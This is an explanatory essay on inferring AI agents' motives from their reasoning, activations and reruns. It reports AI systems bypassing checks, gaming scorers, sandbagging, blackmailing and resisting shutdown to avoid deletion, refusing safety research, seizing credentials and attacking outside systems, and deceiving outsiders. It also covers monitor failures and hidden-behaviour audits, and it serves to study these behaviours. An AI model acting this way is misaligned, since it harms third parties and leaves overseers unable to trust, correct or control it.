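A case about avoiding work shows the method's limits more clearly. The researchers gave Kimi K2 Thinking the small job of setting up an automatic check for type errors (places where code handles the wrong kind of data) in a software library and then saving one new file. The library already contained many such errors, so the check blocked the save. The model could either fix them all or break its instructions by bypassing the check. It bypassed the check in 13% of runs, and its reasoning often included remarks that fixing the errors would be a lot of work.

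The rate at which Kimi took the shortcut fell smoothly as the researchers reduced the number of errors to fix, as expected if it was avoiding effort. If it had misunderstood the job, it should sometimes have recommended leaving the errors alone when asked what somebody else ought to do, but it never did. Both results suggest that the shortcut was deliberate.

The researchers then looked for signs that Kimi knew its user would disapprove. They let it choose between a narrow review of its work that would miss the shortcut and a broad one that would expose it. A model hiding its conduct should choose the narrow review more often after taking the shortcut than after fixing the errors, but Kimi didn't. It may, however, have suspected a test, failed to see that the narrow review would protect it, or been willing to take the shortcut but not to hide it. The researchers concluded that the aversion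 to effort was real and that they had no substantial evidence of anything worse, though they acknowledged that they could easily be wrong.

Under one definition, a harmful action is misalignment if the model knew it was going against the user's intent, and a mistake if it didn't realise it was causing harm. Someone overseeing permissions also needs to know whether an agent took forbidden access for its current task or for later use. Showing that the agent knew the access was forbidden doesn't answer this, because the agent is misaligned by this definition whether it wanted the access to finish Monday's report or to use next year.

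### When a model judges its own conduct

A better-known finding about Kimi K2 Thinking comes from a different test, in which Singh and Kroiz had the model find a secret number between 1 and 1,024 with 15 guesses. After each guess, a program gave a hint to go higher or lower, but the hint was wrong 30% of the time. The program's code revealed which file contained the number, and the model read that file in 76.8% of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards whether this had been a legitimate solution, it answered yes about 80% of the time, but it never answered yes when they asked about the same conduct in the third person.

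They interpret the gap as a degree of rationalisation. An overseer could look for such a gap by showing an agent's request to a fresh copy of the same model, as if another agent had sent it, and asking whether the access is necessary. If the copy says no, the agent probably had the knowledge to see that it was asking for too much. The overseer still wouldn't know whether the agent wanted the access for the present task or for later.

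The secret-number test is also rather artificial. Singh and Kroiz point out in *How to design environments for understanding model motives* that a well-made test would not leave the answer's location in its own code, so a model might think the leak is part of the puzzle. That could explain much of the cheating. It explains less convincingly why the model's verdict changed with the wording of the question, although a model may also defend what it has just done simply because that fits the conversation so far.

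### Ten alarming cases with milder explanations

The same researchers collected ten cases in which a model's conduct looked sinister until somebody investigated it.

| Model | What it did | What investigators found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Invented search results in place of defamatory claims about its developer | It took the claims for an attack that it had learned to ignore |
| Claude 4.5 models | Refused to help with some safety research | They may have taken the requests for attempts to get around their safeguards |
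| Claude Mythos Preview | Used overly aggressive methods to finish tasks | Eagerness to meet the user's goal outweighed the risks |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Blackmailed people who planned to delete it | Removing a prompt to consider its ability to keep pursuing its goals cut the rate from 86% to 18% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Took undesirable actions in tests | It often treated them as puzzles or harmless simulations |
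| Models solving maths problems | Disabled a shutdown mechanism | They didn't know whether the maths or the shutdown came first |
| Gemini models | Took the very action that a test was looking for | They recognised the test and took the action on purpose |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Broke a rule to use only one tool | It had no instructions for what to do when that tool failed |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Copied test answers into a prompt it was supposed to improve | It stopped when it had to note after each turn whether it was at risk of doing so |
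| DeepSeek R1 | Deliberately did badly in an arithmetic test | It often read a document about the test as an instruction to do badly |

Milder conduct isn't always innocent. Someone overseeing permissions would class Claude Mythos Preview's conduct as overreach confined to its task, and a blackmail rate of 18% still needs explaining.

In the shutdown experiment that Palisade Research designed, the investigators had to choose between explanations that all fitted the original behaviour. Singh and Kroiz list three. The models might have wanted to preserve themselves, learned to finish tasks at all costs, or not known which instruction came first.

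When Google DeepMind clarified its instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro to put shutdown first, the model did not resist, even with the maths unfinished and even after it learned that it would be wiped and replaced. This fits confusion about priorities better than determination to finish at all costs or concern for its own survival.

The result is good evidence that unclear priorities caused Gemini's resistance, but it doesn't rule out a weak preference for staying on that always gives way to a clear order. For most purposes, an overseer can tolerate such a preference as long as the order is there. However, unclear priorities don't explain why some models in Schlatter and colleagues' tests resisted despite an explicit instruction not to.

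The same approach explained DeepSeek R1's poor arithmetic. The model read in a document that if it scored above 50%, it would not be deployed and would be trained to remove its knowledge. It scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs. Singh and Kroiz moved the warning to a list of changes, with a note that the policy still applied but that models were no longer meant to see it. They also removed a sentence that seemed to invite the model to aim for deployment. The rate of underperformance fell to 4.2%, although a high score still had the same consequences. In OpenAI's o3, clarifying the user's intent lowered the rate from 31.6% to zero.

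### Why the next case could be different

The researchers chose these ten cases to show that alarming conduct often has a benign cause, so the cases are of little use for estimating how often it does. Even if the ten had been sampled at random, finding them all benign would be weak evidence that malign cases are rare. If 26% of all such cases were malign, a random sample of ten would still contain no malign cases about one time in twenty.

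The record also mostly covers models that misread their situation. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which collects reported incidents from public sources, notes that incompetence becomes a less plausible explanation for some kinds of behaviour as models get better at understanding instructions. Its scoring would tend to understate any shift away from ordinary error, because the prompt tells the AI model that classifies incidents to assume such an error when in doubt. This rule is a sensible way to avoid false accusations, but a competent agent with something to hide would have reason to choose situations where an ordinary error is believable, and the rule would then classify its behaviour as an error.

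In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude models had attacked real computer systems because they believed they were in a simulation, as they had repeatedly written in their reasoning. The company withdrew this explanation after it reran the models with altered evidence, asked them follow-up questions and examined their internal states. It concluded that their reasoning had been biased towards that belief, and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed. The revised account still involved no goals beyond the assigned task, so it moved the explanation from honest error towards overreach rather than accumulation.

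### How far written reasoning reflects what drives a model

Model forensics starts from written reasoning, so its results depend partly on how much a model leaves out. Researchers usually measure this by planting a hint, such as a suggested answer to an exam question, and checking whether a model that relied on the hint discloses this in its reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites earlier work in which reasoning models did so less than 20% of the time. If agents that requested access partly for later use also mentioned this only 20% of the time, an overseer who found no mention of it should lower the odds that later use was a factor by only a fifth.

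Whether a model mentions a cue it follows also depends on where and how the cue appears. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) tested 15 open-weight models on 5,100 samples containing an explicit or implied cue about what the user would prefer, either in the user's message or in a tool's output. All 15 models were more likely to follow a cue without mentioning it when it came from a tool. Implied cues were also more likely than explicit ones to be followed without mention in 28 of 30 comparisons. More reasoning reduced this behavior in OpenAI's open models but didn't consistently do so in the others.

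Agents often learn about permissions in this way. The wholesaler's agent would probably learn from a settings file when a key expires, and nobody would tell it outright that keys without expiry dates survive reviews. If that fact influenced its request, the agent would be less likely to mention it in its reasoning than it would be to mention an instruction from the sales manager. The experiment didn't establish why models leave such cues out. Tailoring an answer to someone's preference may take so little thought that a model doesn't need to write it down, and the same may be true of asking for a broader permission.

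Reasoning can also mislead by what it includes. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested whether models stayed faithful to source texts they had been told to follow, including some the models were inclined to oppose. On those, a Claude Sonnet model argued in 65.1% of its reasoning traces that the source was misinformation and then departed from it. The reasoning looked responsible, and a reader who hadn't seen the original instruction couldn't have known that the model had replaced its task. GPT-4o more often departed from the source without mentioning it. An agent that explains at length why wider access will make the company's data safer may also have replaced its task, so an overseer should compare the explanation with the task the agent received.

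An agent's reasoning can mislead automated reviewers too. When Anthropic tested new monitors on its own incidents, those that read the reasoning missed the most serious one because they accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation. A monitor that sees only an agent's actions can't be misled by such an argument, but it misses cases in which the reasoning openly reveals a plan. It seems best to use both kinds of monitor and investigate when they disagree.

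### Reading a model's internal states

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, before it writes each word. Several tools translate activations into something a person can read. A sparse autoencoder breaks them into recognisable features, such as "computer permissions" or "deception". An activation oracle is a second model trained to answer questions about the activations. These tools might reveal a motive that the agent never writes down.

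Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether such tools help explain ordinary behaviour. They collected thousands of odd responses from models and ran experiments to find the causes. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts because the function's two inputs were named "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in 1 of 30 attempts.

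They then gave another AI model the transcript of such a case and asked it to predict whether a particular change would alter the behaviour. Some of these predictors could also use one of three tools that read the first model's activations, but none of the tools improved the predictions. The tools' output usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but almost never connected the two. The researchers measured this for one tool, a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in prose. Its output explicitly connected the two for only 0.6% of the changes that altered the behaviour. A reading that an agent had "permissions" and "next quarter" in mind would have the same weakness, because both ideas could be present without the second having led to the request.

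In a post about the work, Karvonen and colleagues apply this to a claim from a recent safety report, that a model saw bypassing a permission as legitimate. The claim is reassuring only if the model wouldn't have bypassed the permission had it seen doing so as illegitimate, and reading its activations can't establish that. They regard causal claims based on such tools as suggestive until an experiment confirms them. They note that most of the behaviours they studied were simple mistakes, and that more sophisticated behaviour, such as deceiving a grader, might leave clearer traces. Overseers care mainly about the second kind, so the negative result doesn't make the tools useless.

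In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured more directly how well investigators find a tendency that a model conceals. They trained 56 versions of the model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests or trying to make users emotionally attached, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each version and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right.

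The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%. It had a helper model write many text fragments, which the target then continued outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or altered activations did less well overall but helped in particular cases. For example, the investigator found one model's hidden opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs by conversation, 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 of 16 with an activation oracle.

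The investigator's success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. It succeeded least often with models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations and then undergone the stronger training against confession. Across all the tools, it succeeded with this group in 22.2% of runs on average, and no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. The hidden behaviours came from narrow, deliberate training, which may make them easier to find than a tendency that develops gradually. But Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a stronger investigator might do better.

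Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that an agent secretly accumulates access, and an audit would catch such an agent 58% of the time and never accuse an honest one. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls to about 4.5%. With a detection rate of 22.2%, it falls only to about 8%.

Real audits will sometimes flag honest agents wrongly, and AuditBench can't show how often, because every model in it has a hidden behaviour. One tool tested in AuditBench altered a model's activations to make it more honest, but the altered models often claimed misalignment they didn't have. The investigator then followed these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%. An overseer who obtained a confession of access-seeking this way would still need to find the behaviour itself.

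### One request from the sales-report agent

In week 11, the wholesaler's agent asked to read all staff calendars. Suppose it wrote: "The manager wants to know why the northern region had a poor week. I need the staff calendars to check for absences." The manager can confirm having asked this, and absences are a plausible reason for the poor week. But the agent doesn't explain why it needs the other regions' calendars, when a list of northern absences would be enough.

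Suppose the agent wrote in its reasoning that the all-staff permission is the only one that works when nobody is signed in. The engineer can check this, and it is often true of calendar software. If the claim is true here, the agent would have asked for the smallest permission it knew of. It is only slightly reassuring if the reasoning doesn't mention later weeks.

The engineer could then rebuild the situation from saved files and run each version 30 times, as Karvonen and colleagues did. The results below are invented.

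| Version | Runs in which the agent asks for all calendars |
|---|---|
| As it happened | 24 of 30 |
| Access ends when the report is finished | 23 of 30 |
| The manager asks something that absences can't explain | 1 of 30 |
| The agent already has a list of northern absences | 3 of 30 |

The third row makes a fixed habit of asking for calendars unlikely, and the fourth suggests that the agent mostly wanted to know who had been away. The second row is only weak evidence against a plan to use the calendars later. With so few runs, the true rate could have fallen by as much as 24 percentage points. The agent's immediate need could also have hidden a second motive, as the other concerns hid the effect of the country in the investors' email.

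The three requests in the last row deserve more attention because the agent already had what the task required in those runs. The engineer could keep the list in place and vary only whether the access lasts. If agents asked for the calendars in 10% of runs when access lasted and 5% when it didn't, the engineer would need about 430 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

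To test for concealment, the engineer could let the agent choose which permissions to list in a weekly summary for its reviewer, then check whether it omits the calendars more often than other permissions of similar size. Running the same test on a copy told to hide its calendar access would help, because if the test missed that copy, a clean result for the real agent would be weak evidence against concealment. The wholesaler probably couldn't examine the model's activations, since most companies rent their models from a developer. Even if it could, a finding that the agent regarded the request as routine would fit most of the explanations.

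None of this has to delay the report. The engineer can send the agent the list of northern absences and refuse it access to the calendars the same morning, then run the experiments only if the agent asks for access again after it has the list.

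## What investigations of real incidents concluded about motive

After a real incident, investigators have to infer an agent's motive from the records it left, and sometimes from reruns of the same model. Three cases from 2026 have public accounts detailed enough to examine. In all three, agents took access that nobody had offered them, mostly during tests in which the usual safeguards were off. None was a slow sequence of approved requests like the furniture wholesaler's. An agent shows that it will exceed what people allowed when it gets past a barrier, which it never has to do if its overseer approves every request. The cases are therefore only indirect evidence about gradual accumulation.

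### Claude Mythos Preview and missing credentials

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document for its model Claude Mythos Preview, describes episodes in which earlier versions of the model searched for credentials (passwords and keys) and tried to get out of restricted environments and widen their own permissions. In several cases they obtained credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld, including some for messaging services and stored code.

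According to *Section 4a*, a summary of the card's alignment assessment, the model tried to get round a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single responses), most often when it lacked credentials or a service was down. It started helper agents with looser permissions in another group of cases, also below 0.01%. A company that generates ten million completions could still see hundreds of cases of each kind. Anthropic's staff most often remarked that the final model was overeager and kept trying when it needed a person's help to get past an obstacle.

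Vellum's *Everything You Need to Know About Claude Mythos* reports that Anthropic was "fairly confident" that the worrying behaviour came from finishing tasks by unwanted means and not from hidden goals. The timing supports this, because a model collecting credentials for later use would have had reason to look for them when everything was working, although a careful one might also wait for an outage to make the search look justified.

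Anthropic also examined the internal activity of earlier versions of the model while they were covering up what they had done, and found that features associated with concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active. This is evidence against an honest mistake, since the model seems to have represented its conduct as something to hide. But it doesn't show what the model intended to use the access for. The same features might well be active in an agent that hides a shortcut so that its work will pass review and in one that saves a password for later use.

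The evidence favours task-bound overreach. A learned habit could also have contributed, because further training seems to have made the most severe episodes rarer. Those episodes came from earlier training versions, according to the newsletter *Agentic AI*. To exclude strategic accumulation, an investigator would need to know whether the model ever went back to a credential after the task that prompted the search. Anthropic was judging its own model, and a 24-hour check before staff could use it had missed the worst behaviour. Anthropic reached a similar verdict on its later model Mythos 5.1, finding the relevant behaviour in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions and judging that it served the user's task.

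### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could attack software. Each agent had to obtain a secret string, called a flag, by exploiting one specified flaw in a program. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through shared software storage, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They gained administrator-level rights over parts of its systems and copied private data and code.

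OpenAI later published a technical report. A second account came from an investigation by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the safety organisation Redwood Research. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

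OpenAI attributes the attack to reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score without doing the task as intended. It says the agents were looking for solutions to their test questions. Much of its evidence concerns impossible tasks. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents with solvable tasks probably finished sooner and had less time to find the board, which would explain some of the gap. Still, the pattern fits the laboratory finding that agents take far more shortcuts when the official route is blocked.

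Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reached a somewhat different conclusion: the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the message board. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce correct flags. But they believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the specified flaw.

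That scorer didn't exist. OpenAI's scoring didn't involve reading the transcripts, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. They didn't need the access they gained at Hugging Face, even to cheat. An overseer who looked only at what the task required might have seen no connection between the task and the attack, and suspected a larger plan.

The investigators had an AI model classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several.

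| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials more broadly | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The third row looks most like accumulation. But only three of the 100 agents showed no interest in the scorer, so at least 63 of the 66 that wanted infrastructure or credentials also had a motive related to passing the test. Their reasoning alone can't show whether they would have sought the wider access without that motive.

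Honest error is a poor explanation for the attack as a whole. In a check of 10 to 30 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found many remarks by agents that the conduct was not an intended part of the task, and no agent that had concluded it was. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but continued because its task was impossible and other agents were doing the same.

### How far the evidence on Hugging Face can be trusted

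The two accounts aren't fully independent. OpenAI drew on the outside investigation when it wrote its own report. The investigators took no payment, but they depended on OpenAI for data, and OpenAI could remove confidential details from what they published.

Wijk and colleagues also couldn't read all the material themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They warn that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and may have given too charitable a picture. They didn't have time to check the classifications of motive closely. They also couldn't run the main research model to test whether an agent would still have joined if one detail were different, so their evidence about motive is limited to what agents did and wrote.

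Even that record has flaws. The investigators found that agents had falsified tool results in about 7% of the transcripts, apparently in small experiments. OpenAI states that none of the manipulation attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see, though the investigators and OpenAI may be referring to different logs. Both found that the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer and showed little sign of trying to deceive people, but inferring motive from a log requires knowing whether the agent could change it.

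### Access for other agents and later runs

An agent that attacks another company to pass its own test is overreaching to complete its task. Many of these agents also took actions that could help only someone else.

Wijk and colleagues found that agents usually shared what they discovered without any clear benefit to themselves. Some set up programs to report on the scorer after the agents themselves had submitted their answers and stopped running. Others volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own attempt but might help the other agents. The agent that had started the message board passed its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and far more time left.

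Several things could explain this without a long-term plan. The agents all expected the same scorer, so a way to fool it would help them all. Some volunteers thought they had already spoiled their chances, so they had little to lose. Training is another likely cause. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and believes they generalised this to channels it hadn't provided. During one training run for the main model, the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply.

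OpenAI found the same pattern in how agents dealt with obstacles. One agent in training had to publish a post with a particular timestamp, but its tools could not set one. It gave itself administrator rights on the machine, changed the time and received a positive score. Such behaviour became more common as training went on.

Just before the attack, events happened to test whether the agents' access-seeking was a habit. Agents in earlier tests had built a message board and gained administrator rights over the shared storage. On June 27 a security alert led OpenAI's staff to this activity, but the people on call advised that the test could continue. After an outage, OpenAI rebuilt the storage, erasing the messages, and withdrew the agents' credentials. Tests resumed on July 7, and by the next day agents had built a new board by a different method. Their tendency to seek access had outlasted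 the clean-up, although capable agents in the same situation might also have thought of the idea afresh.

In a later run on July 19, agents running on another internal model found keys and code that the earlier agents had left in the storage, and used them to regain administrator rights. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the earlier agents had planned for this; nobody had cleared the material away. The later agents came across it incidentally, then deliberately chose to use it.

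Task-bound overreach therefore explains why most agents joined the attack, but not everything they did with the access. Collecting credentials for other agents' tasks goes beyond an agent's own task, so it is a limited form of strategic accumulation. The agents still seem to have been trying to pass tests. One of the main coordinators hoped that Hugging Face's systems would lead to the programs it was supposed to attack. It appeared to lose interest when other agents found no connection, though an agent that wanted power for its own sake would have had reason to stay.

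One instance of access remains unexplained. On July 13, the last day that Wijk and colleagues examined, agents regained administrator credentials for OpenAI's storage, and the investigators don't know what the agents used them for, if anything. The investigators also had no mandate to ask how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances. The evidence doesn't rule out broader aims in a few agents, but it gives no good reason to assume them.

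### Anthropic's assessment of its own models

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems during security tests. The instructions told each model that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The instructions also didn't specify which systems were in scope.

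Anthropic found two faults: the biased reasoning that had led it to withdraw its July explanation, and recklessness, meaning a willingness to cause harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. It found no goals beyond that task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to evade oversight. Unlike the investigators at OpenAI, it could rerun its models with altered evidence.

| Model | What Anthropic changed | What happened |
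|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Added strong clues that the outside systems were real | Little change in its actions |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Stated plainly that it was on the real internet | It abandoned its original route, but in 22% of runs looked for a simulated one |
| Internal research model | Offered a way to give up without penalty, just after its target had gone down | It gave up in every run |
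| Claude Opus 4.7 | Added evidence that the company it had found was real | It acted against the company in 67% of runs, compared with 69% originally |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Added a notice that access was not permitted | 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Added an instruction that access was prohibited | 0% |

The four incidents have slightly different explanations. Opus 4.7 knew the company was real, but the company's name was nearly identical to that of its fictional target, and the model assumed the organisers had arranged access. It stopped when somebody told it otherwise. This was partly an honest error, which belongs with incidental growth of permissions, and partly carelessness, because the model almost never questioned its authorisation. When asked who had authorised it, Opus 4.7 conceded every time that it had no authorisation.

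The internal research model accepted a way out, which is good evidence of overreach, since an agent that wanted the access for itself would have had a reason to decline. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to end its task eight times, but a software fault prevented it. It then entered another organisation's system while looking for its target. An agent trying to accumulate access would be unlikely to keep trying to quit.

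Claude Mythos 5 is the hardest case. It released harmful software that outside systems installed, then used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. It also looked for money to pay for a phone number, which it needed to register an account. The instrumental convergence thesis predicts that an agent will seek money, accounts and credentials, but here each was part of a plan to capture one flag.

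Anthropic measured the bias in Mythos 5's belief that it was in a simulation by showing the same evidence, piece by piece, to fresh copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged that the systems were real in about 1% of its steps. Readings of its internal states weakly suggested that it had doubts it didn't write down. Anthropic considers these readings inconclusive, and notes that a description such as "building a justification" may just summarise what the model was writing.

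Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of reruns when the last thing it had read was a message restricting it to its assigned systems. It stopped in 40% when the message had come three steps earlier, and never stopped without the message. An agent that accepts a limit and soon goes past it may therefore be responding to its own more recent work, so a quick relapse gives an overseer only weak evidence that the agent had pretended to agree.

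### Habit behind the overreach

Anthropic's later simulations suggest that a learned tendency also contributed to the models' behavior in these tests. In one scenario, the only solution to a security task lay outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In ordinary programming and data work, Mythos 5 tried to leave its restricted environment in 59% of runs, compared with 15% for Opus 5 and none for Mythos 5.1. The differences between models are more informative than the rates themselves, because the scenarios were deliberately provocative and models acted harmfully in the security task only after convincing themselves that some or all of it was fake.

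When Anthropic trained Mythos 5, it left out some tasks that rewarded a model for accepting that it couldn't succeed, which it now calls a mistake. On a scale of biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), a copy trained with more of these tasks averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic also simulated a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack. None of eight ordinary Claude models carried it out, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 trained in settings that encouraged reward hacking did so in 38% of runs.

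Habit and overreach can both explain the same act. A model may take access to finish its task, and do so readily because training has rewarded it for finishing by whatever means. For Mythos 5 and the internal research model, the evidence favours this combination. It doesn't rule out that either model would accumulate access strategically in a longer job, because each agent worked alone on a single test and had no later task to save access for.

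### Outside checks on Anthropic's account

Anthropic reached these conclusions about its own models, and its first explanation had been too generous to them. Its September assessment also left out a fifth incident, from the UK AI Security Institute's tests of Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of the institute's 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. The testers had deliberately given it internet access. Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026) reports that the model invented identities and used them to submit malicious code to a public site. Deceiving outsiders to finish a task is still compatible with overreach, but it makes the September incidents a poor guide to how far the same model would go.

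In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They didn't think the report came close to ruling out misalignment with confidence. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing from the review.

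METR has also agreed to investigate the four incidents themselves, but it doesn't appear to have published any findings by early December 2026. The agreement lets its investigators read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and question staff about confidential matters. They could therefore check whether any of the models sought similar access when no unfinished task gave them a reason to, which the published accounts don't establish.
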